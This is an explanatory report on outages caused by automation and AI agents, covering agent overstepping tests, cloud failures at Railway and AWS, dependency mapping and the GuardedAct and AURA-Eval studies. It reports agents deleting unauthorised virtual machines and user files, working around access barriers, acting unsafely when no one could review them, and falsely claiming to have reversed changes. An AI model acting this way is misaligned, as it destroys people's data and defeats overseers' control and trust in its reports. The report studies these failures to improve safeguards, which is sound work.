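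*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless requests that they could fulfil without exceeding their authority. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions included a declaration of consent, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed the declaration. The published rate and significance level are consistent with 13 cases out of 76. If so, the true rate with the declaration could still be as high as about 4%. The result suggests that a brief statement of what the user allows can greatly reduce overstepping. These rates cover every kind of overstepping, so the rates for deletions alone would be no higher and probably lower.

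OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) comes closest to giving a rate of destructive action per task. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added its standard policy on when to ask the user first, both rates were 0.0%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so destructive actions are probably less common in ordinary use.

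Ordinary work can still produce situations that tests leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user inside the company who authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers) numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them where it looked, so it chose 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It stopped programs running on them and deleted working files. The agent later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI says such behaviour was rare but more common than with the previous model.

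Rare mistakes add up when agents do a lot of work. If one task in 100,000 ended in a wrongful deletion, a company whose agents completed 10,000 tasks a day would have one about every ten days. None of the tests is precise enough to rule out a rate that low.

### Agents compared with scripts and careless people

Abdelwahab argues that agents stick less closely than people to what they were asked to do. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Amazon says a person or an ordinary tool with the same permissions could do the same damage.

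A script written to manage Crane's domains would not have looked through his files for another use of the token. A script written to delete virtual machine 1 would have stopped with an error when it could not find that machine. An engineer can work out a script's blast radius by reading its commands and tracing what they affect, but for an agent, the engineer has to consider everything its permissions allow, including permissions it might find along the way.

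OpenAI measured this persistence by placing models in work tasks just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off other safeguards that might have blocked the attempts. This behavior is hard to remove completely because users often want an agent to try another route.

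The evidence here does not show that an agent destroys more data per task than a hurried engineer with the same access. OpenAI's tests compare models with one another, and Al Hasan and Biswas collected only failures by AI tools. Knight Capital's technicians also kept going after a mistake and made it worse. Grigorev saw his agent announce the "destroy" command and thought it was reasonable, so he might well have run it himself.

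Some agent failures look just like old programming errors. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 deleted personal files on several users' computers. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex and is quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to redirect HOME, the setting that gives the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can touch. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his personal folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, and a developer reported losing a live database, according to *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

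A careless programmer could write the same error into a script, but the script would probably fail the same way every time, so testing would have a good chance of catching it. The model made the mistake only occasionally, and it affected "a handful" of users, The Decoder reported, because they were all using the same model. One flaw in a popular model can appear at thousands of firms at once, whereas engineers at different firms have different bad habits. A shared model also makes agents easier to improve, because one fix can reach every firm that uses it. OpenAI's measured rates fell sharply between July and September, faster than an industry could retrain its staff.

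Some agents also misreport what they have done. Al Hasan and Biswas found 189 labels for unsupported claims, forged evidence or unjustified assurances. One agent insisted that it had reversed a forbidden change when it had not. A safeguard such as Railway's 48-hour delay depends on someone noticing the deletion in time, which is less likely when the agent reports success.

### What agents may do in control rooms, markets and payments

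All these incidents happened in software, where developers routinely let agents run commands on live systems. They do not show that agents have similar authority elsewhere. Human decisions and fixed protection settings, not AI agents, caused the failures in Texas, Virginia and Iberia. It is unclear how much authority grid operators have given agents since, so concerns about agents that switch power lines are still about what could happen.

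An agent can also do harm when it only gives advice and a person approves the action. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of the recent outages of its shopping site involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon counts this as a human error whose effects its systems should have contained.

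Financial trading software mostly follows fixed rules, as Knight's did. The Bank of England judged in April 2026 that agents did not yet threaten the whole financial system, but individual firms could still be using them.

Agents' authority is easiest to document in payments. OpenAI's models can make purchases on a user's behalf, and by default a written policy sets out when they must get approval first. In OpenAI's office tests, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra destroyed nothing in these tests, but it still made some unauthorised payments. The policy works only when the model follows it, so a user who wants a firm spending limit needs one that the bank or card company enforces.

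## Cloud outages started by automation, 2025 and 2026

Cloud companies let automated programs suspend accounts, update network addresses and replace failed machines, usually without a person approving each change. Most of these programs are far simpler than AI agents, but they change live systems just as fast. In October 2025 and May 2026, such programs started outages that continued for hours after the original mistake was corrected.

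### Railway, 19 May 2026

Less than four weeks after an AI agent deleted PocketOS's data at Railway, almost everything Railway hosted became unreachable. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud had wrongly suspended Railway's account in an automated action that affected many customers. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*.

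Railway ran its customers' programs on Google Cloud, AWS and its own machines. The suspension immediately stopped the machines at Google. The others kept running, but they depended on Railway's control plane, which also ran at Google. A control plane configures and directs the parts of a system that serve users, and Railway's kept track of which machine held each customer's program.

A request to a website hosted by Railway first reaches an edge proxy, a server that forwards it to the right machine. The proxies got their lists of routes from the control plane and kept temporary copies, called a cache. After the control plane stopped, the proxies used those copies until they expired. The proxies could not get new ones, so visitors received "404" errors for websites whose machines were running normally. Routes expire because programs move between machines, but an old route would have been more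 useful that night than none.

The main events were:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Engineers discover the suspension |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent request with Google |
| 22:29 | Railway regains access to its account, but its machines at Google are still off |
| 22:35 | Cached routes begin to expire |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
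| 01:30 | Machines at Google begin to recover |
| 01:38 | The proxies serve traffic again |
| 02:47 | GitHub begins limiting Railway's requests |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that its dashboard interface and logins work |
| 06:14 | Railway starts monitoring the repaired system |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

Some of the times in the report are inconsistent. It puts the suspension at 22:20, ten minutes after the first alarm and a minute after engineers had found the cause, so the suspension must have begun earlier. It also describes the network as running on cached routes for an hour, although they began to expire at 22:35. Both could be true if the routes expired gradually. Railway's figure of about eight hours covers 22:20 to 06:14, but the official end came nearly ten hours after the first alarm.

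Railway regained access to its account 19 minutes after the first alarm, six minutes before the first routes expired. However, the disks, machines and network each had to be restored separately. If the machines had come back with the account, customers hosted elsewhere might hardly have noticed the outage. The disks were ready by 23:54, but the network took until about 01:30. Railway was still waiting to learn whether Google had caused that delay.

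The recovery caused more problems. Customers' requests to install new software had piled up, so Railway paused them and released them gradually to avoid overloading its systems. The outage had also emptied Railway's caches, which led to a burst of requests to GitHub, where many customers store their code. GitHub limits how many requests a client can make, and enforcing that limit temporarily blocked logins and builds. The caches normally kept Railway below the limit, so the limit mattered only during a recovery.

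InfoQ reported that customers also could not retrieve their database backups during the outage, because doing so required the same dashboard and API. The backups were intact, unlike those that seemed lost in the PocketOS case, but customers could not use them to move to another host that night.

### What Railway's tests had covered

Railway ran its control plane in several zones, which are separate groups of data centres. It had checked, in staging and with live traffic, that the control plane could lose several machines and components without affecting users. But all the zones depended on one Google account, so the account's suspension disabled them together.

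Khanduri and De Arkland call this a hard dependency, meaning nothing could take over when it failed. Railway's engineers knew where their control plane ran, and in a February 2026 report quoted by InfoQ, the company acknowledged "tightly coupled systems with a large blast radius". Even so, Railway designed the network on the assumption that traffic could continue through the other providers if one failed. Google's automated system presumably had no record that suspending this account would make websites at AWS unreachable.

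Railway could have tested a disconnection from Google and still missed the dependency. If the test had lasted only ten minutes, the cached routes would probably not have expired, and the test would have passed. A planned outage meant to find dependencies therefore has to last longer than the caches.

Railway is spreading its databases across AWS and its own machines, and it plans to use Google only as a backup for the systems that carry customers' traffic. This should prevent a repeat, whether the cause is a suspension, a billing mistake or a fault at Google.

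### How AWS emptied its own directory entry

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two copies of the same program removed every network address for DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's northern Virginia region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services there store their data in DynamoDB.

Before using DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to get the address of a machine that can answer. AWS changes these addresses constantly as machines fail or demand grows. A program called the Planner writes plans that list the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans independently in different zones, so updates continue if one copy fails.

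On the night of 19 October, this happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then met unusually long delays while updating the directory.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly put one of them into effect.
3. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. Meanwhile the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
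5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address disappeared from the entry.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. It also left the records so inconsistent that no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair them by hand.

The check and the clean-up were both sensible, but the check was safe only if the plan took effect soon afterwards, and the clean-up assumed that no Enactor was still applying an old plan. Updates normally finished quickly, so nobody could see from ordinary operation that the two could conflict. An AI agent that inspects a system, spends ten minutes on a solution and then applies it can make the same mistake as the delayed Enactor, especially if other agents are changing the same system. Checking again just before the change makes this less likely, and combining the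 check and the change into a single step can rule it out.

Some services outside Virginia failed too. Some logins to Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, failed in every region because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because one of its subsystems returned invalid account data. The centre's designers had planned for that subsystem to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid data.

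### Why the outage outlasted the repair

Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. Customers regained their connections to DynamoDB over the next 15 minutes as outdated cached entries expired. But EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., so about 80% of its 14-hour disruption came after the DNS repair.

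EC2's management software holds a claim, called a lease, on each physical server. A lease expires unless the software renews it, which requires DynamoDB. During the DNS fault, the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running were not affected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. At 2:25 a.m. the software began renewing leases on so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

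This is a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop keeps the failure going after its trigger is gone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program handles 1,000 requests a minute in order of arrival, and anyone who waits five minutes gives up and sends a new request. The program does not detect that the old request has expired, so it still spends time on it.

If 9,000 requests arrive at once, the program answers 5,000 in the first five minutes. The other 4,000 senders try again. The program spends four minutes on their expired requests and has one minute left to answer 1,000 of the new ones in time. It answers more in the next round, and everyone has an answer after 17 minutes.

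If 10,000 requests arrive at once, 5,000 senders have to try again. The program now needs the full five minutes to work through their expired requests, and by then their retries have expired too. This repeats in every later round, so those 5,000 senders never get an answer, although the program is working at full speed and nothing is broken. An engineer who tested it with 9,000 requests would have seen it recover in 17 minutes.

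A system in this state does not recover until someone reduces the incoming work or empties the queue. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. They proceeded carefully and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the management servers, which cleared those servers' queues. Every physical server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

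The backlog then moved to the system that gives new virtual machines their network settings. Some machines went into service before their settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed the automatic health checks run by AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. The alternating results created extra work that slowed the health checks, and an automatic safeguard took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors. Spain's automatic load shedding had likewise worsened the Iberian blackout.

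*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced a common framework for failures of this kind. Brooker (2021) quotes its main recommendation, to treat the feedback loop as the root cause because many triggers can start the same loop. AWS's response addressed both the trigger and the loop. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to test how the lease software recovers, to limit incoming work in another system according to its queue length, and to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. The last three measures probably matter more, since they would also help after an unforeseen fault.

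Railway's outage also continued after its trigger had ended, but apparently for a different reason. Its machines stayed off because they had to be restarted in stages, and no feedback loop is known to have kept them off. Railway may have avoided starting such a loop by pausing its customers' queued installations.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected a common cause. One theory was that AI models had found so many security flaws that companies were rushing to install patches and breaking their own systems. There is good evidence for part of this theory, but not that rushed patching caused most of the outages.

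Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the statements of the companies and agencies. With later explanations added, the main cases look like this:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect exposed by heavy load | Microsoft denies that AI or agents caused it |
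| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New router and a flood of network messages | No public evidence |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Internal software bug | Alleged by unnamed sources and a senator's office |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Unspecified technology problem | No public evidence |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | No public evidence |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Officials confirm patching, but who or what found the flaw is unclear |

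ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated", and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said they were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated effort by another country. These statements are consistent with the patching theory, because organisations responding to the same pressure can each break their own systems independently. In the terms used for blackouts, that would be a common cause rather than a cascade.

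The interruptions at the NSA are the best evidence for the theory. Clayton said that some systems did not restart as expected after staff patched flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that AI had recently helped find extensive flaws in PHP. Matishak's source confirmed Clayton's explanation, but Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that nobody had established whether AI or a person found the flaw behind this patch.

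The evidence on banks is mixed. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed AI-related security patching for recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given Congress the same explanation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, could not verify that report. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. A bad patch could have introduced it, but the bank has not said so.

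The two largest disruptions had other known causes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a defect in its email gateways that made servers stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another Microsoft service had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft had designed for all three conditions at once. When servers failed, the system automatically redistributed their traffic, which presumably overloaded others. Microsoft traced the defect to a network fix it began installing in the summer, but has not said what the fix was for.

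The technical fault at the FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports over 12,000 cancelled flights. The head of the agency told Congress that the trouble began when someone installed a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line (Scripps News, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). A contractor said that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages (Scripps News, *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop*, 2026). The two explanations are consistent, and neither involves AI.

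The week may also have been less unusual than it seemed. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that the outage tracker Downdetector received nearly six million complaints in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly figure in a year. But the tracker had recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, against a typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software firm Honeycomb, told Walker that these were cascading failures of a kind that had existed for decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

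### Approving a patch without seeing its effects

Fixing flaws found by AI could cause outages, according to Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that an AI model finds a flaw within seconds but may not predict what else the fix will break, and that the person approving the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The approver, who is supposed to guard against undeclared dependencies, then has no more information about them than the model.

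None of the published explanations for the November outages reveals what the approvers saw, so Shah's argument is still a conjecture about these cases.

Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. If each fix had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important at a given company, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400. This exaggerates the change for most companies, since few use every Microsoft product. But the risk per fix may also have risen. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update.

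Patching more slowly is also risky, because attackers can use AI to exploit the unpatched flaws. Steinhauer thinks the current disruption is necessary and hopes the number of patches will fall once companies have fixed the underlying problems. Clayton expects more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (quoted in Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*). For now, companies can at least limit the damage from a dependency the approver missed by installing patches on a few machines first and waiting before continuing.

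### Agents as first responders

There is no public evidence that an AI agent caused any of these outages, but companies may soon ask agents to repair similar ones. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal to let agents respond to alarms first and call a person only when they are stuck. He expects this to work in many cases. But he worries that an agent will one day face a problem it can't solve and make it worse by continuing to try. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done since. He also imagines engineers having to fight agents that won't stop.

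This is a forecast, but the AWS outage suggests how it could happen. From 2:25 a.m. the lease software was overloaded, so any repair that sent it more requests would have prolonged the failure. An agent that repeated such a repair every minute could become part of the feedback loop. But AWS's engineers took almost two hours to begin the restarts that worked, and an agent that recognised the overloaded queue might have begun them much sooner.

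## Dependency maps and planned outages as safeguards for agents

An agent that responds to alarms could check each repair against a dependency map and ask a person when the repair looks dangerous. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check, called GuardedAct, which reduced the damage from an AI model's repairs by about 80%. But GuardedAct assumes that the map is complete, which is unlikely in a large company.

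### How engineers find dependencies

Large websites consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) describes public data on more than 17,000 microservices at Alibaba and 18,500 at Meta. No one could map the dependencies in either system from memory. Yet when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to automate dependency mapping in 2008, asking experts was still the only proven method (*Automating Network Application Dependency Discovery*).

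Engineers now combine several sources of evidence:

| Evidence | How it reveals a dependency | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Someone writes down what a service needs | Links that nobody knew about or thought worth recording |
| Request traces | Each service logs its part in handling a request | Services without tracing software, rarely used paths |
| Network connections | Software watches which programs contact each other | Rarely used paths, couplings that send no traffic |
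| Change records | One component fails soon after someone changes another | Couplings that no change has disturbed yet |

Declarations describe what the designers intended. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) warns that they may omit retries, background jobs and fallbacks, the alternatives a program uses when its first choice fails. It therefore maps a demonstration system from traces, which showed 16 services, and marks the links that pass through a message queue. A map of calls alone doesn't show which services need others to keep running, because a service that leaves a message in a queue can often carry on while the recipient is down, whereas one that waits for an answer can't.

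Tracing works only if each service includes the software for it. Old systems and programs bought from other companies often don't, as *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) points out. *TORAI* (2026), which presents a way to diagnose failures when some services lack tracing, adds that teams may not have time to set it up everywhere before a release.

Watching network connections avoids this problem, because the operating system's kernel handles every connection, whichever program makes it. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports a tool that found 32 links among 20 services in three minutes. But the researchers had written the test system themselves and sent requests at a steady rate, so most of the busiest links carried almost exactly the same traffic. They say they have no evidence about rarely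 used paths.

Those paths take a long time to find. If programs use a path at random about once a day, there is a 0.2% chance of seeing it in any three minutes, and a 95% chance requires about three days of monitoring. For a path used about once a quarter, the same chance requires nine months, and by then other parts of the map will be out of date.

Change records can reveal couplings between components that exchange no traffic. If a payment service fails every time someone updates an apparently unrelated web server, the two probably share something. But this evidence appears only after the coupling has caused trouble, and some of it is coincidence. In a company that makes 300 changes a day, about two will fall by chance in the ten minutes before any given failure.

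Shared accounts and human procedures are even harder to map. Railway's zones passed their tests although they all depended on one Google account, and tracing customers' requests would not have revealed that dependency. Network traffic also doesn't show that a repair will work only if someone in another control room answers the phone. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin et al., 2017) recommends design reviews that cover shared infrastructure and outside suppliers.

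Their arithmetic also shows how much one unlisted dependency can matter. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for 53 minutes a year. Five critical dependencies that are each available 99.999% of the time use up 26 of those minutes. An unlisted sixth that is available only 99.9% of the time could add 526 minutes, ten times the allowance.

### How GuardedAct scores a repair

GuardedAct starts with a diagnosis of the fault, a dependency map and recent measurements of the system. It then works in four steps:

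1. An AI model proposes a ranked list of repairs. It can choose from only five types: restarting a service, draining it (letting it finish its work while sending it no more), shifting traffic, limiting requests, and returning to an earlier configuration.
2. GuardedAct tries each repair in a simulation. Simple stand-ins for the services, connected as on the map, replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulation follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds.
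3. It calculates a damage score.
4. It either carries out the repair or asks a person, depending on the score and on how easily someone can undo that type of repair.

The damage score of a repair a is

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a),

where the sum covers every service s within three links, or hops, of the one under repair. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated probability of damage, p(s | a), is the fraction of the simulated minute in which the service performs badly. This means that its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points, or that its 99th-percentile response time (the time within which it answers 99% of requests) has risen by more than 50%.

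Suppose the map lists three services near the one that needs repair and omits a fourth:

| Service | Weight | Probability of damage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listed service | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| Second listed service | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Third listed service | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| **Calculated score** | | | **0.069** |
| Unlisted service | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| **True score** | | | **0.789** |

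The true score is more than 11 times the calculated one. The simulation can't correct the error, because it uses the same map.

The three-hop limit can also leave damage uncounted. Cai and colleagues chose it because effects further away made up less than 2% of the damage in a pilot study. That may be true of a small application, where few services are more than three hops apart, but it is weak evidence about a system with 17,000 services.

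To decide whether to ask a person, GuardedAct calculates its "rollback confidence":

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a)/B_max) · (1 − r(a)).

B_max is the highest score among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The term r(a) measures how easily someone can undo a given type of repair, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a return to an earlier configuration. If the confidence is at least 0.6, GuardedAct acts without asking for approval.

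Suppose the repair in the example is a restart and the worst alternative scores 0.3. The confidence is then 1 − 0.23 × 0.9, or about 0.79, so GuardedAct restarts the service. If the map included the fourth service, the restart would have the highest score and a confidence of 0.10, so a person would have to approve it.

The formula has a weakness even when the map is complete. B(a) can't exceed B_max, so the confidence is never lower than r(a). A return to an earlier configuration therefore always scores at least 0.90 and never goes to a person, however much damage the simulation predicts. Knight Capital's technicians made a similar repair when they removed new code from seven working servers. A fixed limit on B(a) would solve this.

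The traffic weights also understate the importance of backup stores. Discovery tools find very busy services quickly, so a map is more likely to omit a backup store, which would have almost no weight even if someone added it. Losing it would also cause no errors or delays until somebody needed the backup. GuardedAct could not have deleted PocketOS's volume, but only because its five types of repair do not include deletion.

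### What the GuardedAct trials showed

Cai and colleagues ran a demonstration social network on 30 pods, the units in which its services run. They caused five faults: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unreliable network link. They repeated each fault 100 times and compared four ways of responding:

| Method | Trials that recovered within five minutes | Unaffected services that the repair damaged | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
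|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| AI model limited to five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounts for more than half of the reduction in damage and requires no dependency map. The simulation and the human review account for the rest. The simulation took about eight seconds per action, a delay worth accepting to avoid a bad repair. The model that acted directly did worst with the memory leak, where its restarts caused problems in three more services.

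Some results are hard to reconcile. When the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.3, GuardedAct sent only 5% of actions to a person and 94% of trials recovered. Yet removing the threshold reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, which seems too large a drop to come from the 5% of actions that were still being sent to a person.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a real map may be incomplete, and that GuardedAct may repair the wrong service if the repair looks safe in the simulation. They did not measure the effect of missing links, though this would be easy to do by deleting a tenth of the map's links and repeating the trials. Until someone does this, the 5.2% figure applies only to a small system with a good map.

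### Whether models act on the dependencies they can see

Even a complete map helps only if the agent takes it into account. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 scenarios based on records of agents at work. Each scenario stops just before a decision, and the model writes its next thought and action.

The researchers rewrote scenarios to change one aspect of the risk at a time. In 73 scenarios, they changed how much depends on what the agent is about to alter, for example by replacing a personal draft with an email template the whole company uses. In 112, they changed whether someone could undo the effect, for example by making a deletion permanent.

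In about half of the scenarios, the model could safely do what the user wanted, and the five models in the leading group acted unsafely in only 5–7% of these. In the other half, any way of carrying out the request was dangerous, so the model should have asked, refused or suggested something else. The same five models acted unsafely in 27–40% of these scenarios, and the general-purpose open-weight models did so in 58–83%.

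Among the dangerous scenarios, models did worst when the change removed human oversight (60% unsafe on average) or increased the number of people or things directly affected (57%). The unsafe averages for dependencies and reversibility were lower, which is mildly encouraging, but there were few scenarios of each type.

The leading models recognised the danger in 62–79% of the dangerous scenarios, but a quarter to a half of their unsafe actions came after they had recognised it. That share was highest for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's data. A better dependency map would not prevent these mistakes, because the models already had the information.

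Agents working overnight may face the conditions in which models did worst. Of the 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 45 became unsafe once nobody could review the action first. In one scenario, the user had already approved sharing a customer file and could not be reached. All nine models compared shared it, although eight had acted safely in the original. Some models were much more consistent than others; Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, changed from safe to unsafe in only two of its ten cases overall.

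AI models judged the answers. When Shang and colleagues compared a panel of AI judges with people on 84 safety decisions, the two agreed on 79%. The tested models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which destroyed nothing in OpenAI's office tests, so current models may do better. But every scenario gives the model the relevant facts, so the test measures how models treat dependencies they are told about, not whether they would look for others.

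### Google's planned outages

A planned outage can expose a dependency that nobody has mapped. Google used planned outages for Chubby, a service that helps programs find each other and lets many copies of a program agree on which one is in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports 61 outages in a combined 700 days of operation at several Chubby installations. All but nine lasted less than 30 seconds and barely affected most applications. Each installation therefore had a longer outage about once every 11 weeks on average.

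Chubby failed so rarely that developers tended to treat it as always available. Whenever Chubby chose a new lead machine, which usually took a few seconds, one team's system started a recovery that lasted tens of minutes on hundreds of machines.

Google first relied on declarations. Teams had to explain how they would use Chubby, and reviewers had to approve their plans before they could use the shared installations. But developers often could not predict how their services would grow. One project used Chubby to record a small number of uploads. Two other services then adopted its code for many more users and eventually took up more space than all of Chubby's other users combined. Moving the data elsewhere took about a year. Burrows admits that the early reviews were not thorough enough, though even careful reviewers of the first project might not have foreseen how two other services would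 use its code.

Later, Google began switching Chubby off on purpose. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that people build on the performance they get rather than the performance they were promised. The worldwide Chubby installation was so reliable that some teams had built services that could not work without it. Google therefore set an availability target for Chubby, and engineers caused an outage in any quarter when real failures had not brought availability down to that target. Teams then discovered unwise dependencies within a few months of adding them instead of years later. This account is from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely rewritten, so Google's current practice may differ.

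Google didn't need a list of the services that used Chubby to run such an outage. It only had to know that Chubby existed and see what stopped working. But switching a service off does not show what happens when it returns wrong answers, as part of AWS's support system did in October 2025. The outage also has to be short, because a 99.99% availability target allows only about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter. Some caches last longer than that, so a service that relies on one could keep working throughout the outage and its dependency would go unnoticed. Testing combinations of components would require far more outages.

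Planned outages are also unsuitable for testing the risk of permanent damage. Engineers can switch Chubby back on, but they can't delete a live volume to test whether its backups survive. They can try the deletion on a copy of the system, but the copy may store its backups differently. Burrows reports that Chubby lost data six times in a few dozen years of combined operation. Software errors caused four of the losses, and operators caused the other two during upgrades meant to avoid those errors. A ten-minute planned outage would not have revealed either danger.

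### Evidence on fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately making components fail, slow down or return errors. Google notes that its purpose differs from that of the Chubby outages, which were meant to discourage people from relying too much on Chubby, although fault injection can also teach users what to expect.

Some researchers use a dependency map to choose which faults to inject. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) proposes simulating failures on a map made from traces before causing real ones. This is safer, but a simulation can't reveal a link that the traces missed. A live test can, if someone thinks to switch off the right component. In *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models*, 15 of the 16 services on the map were eligible for failure, and the researchers had filtered out traces of the underlying infrastructure. Testers who chose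 their targets from such a map would never switch off a shared account.

There is less evidence on how many real outages these tests prevent. In its account, Google explains convincingly why the Chubby outages should help, but does not say how many dependencies they exposed or whether serious failures became rarer. Comparing similar services with and without planned outages would be more informative, though few companies would want to leave half their services untested.

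### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose an agent carries out the same kind of repair 300 times without causing damage. If each repair has a probability p of causing damage, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper limit on the chance of damage per trial |
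|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. At 1%, an agent that makes 200 repairs a day would make about two damaging ones daily. Planned outages provide evidence much more slowly, since one per quarter gives only 20 trials in five years.

The limit applies only to repairs sampled in the same way as the trials. Suppose a repair causes damage only during a billing job that runs for seven hours each month, about 1% of the time. If engineers run 300 trials at random times, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will take place during the job. If the job always runs at night and they run every trial on a weekday morning, they will never see a failure, even after 30,000 trials.

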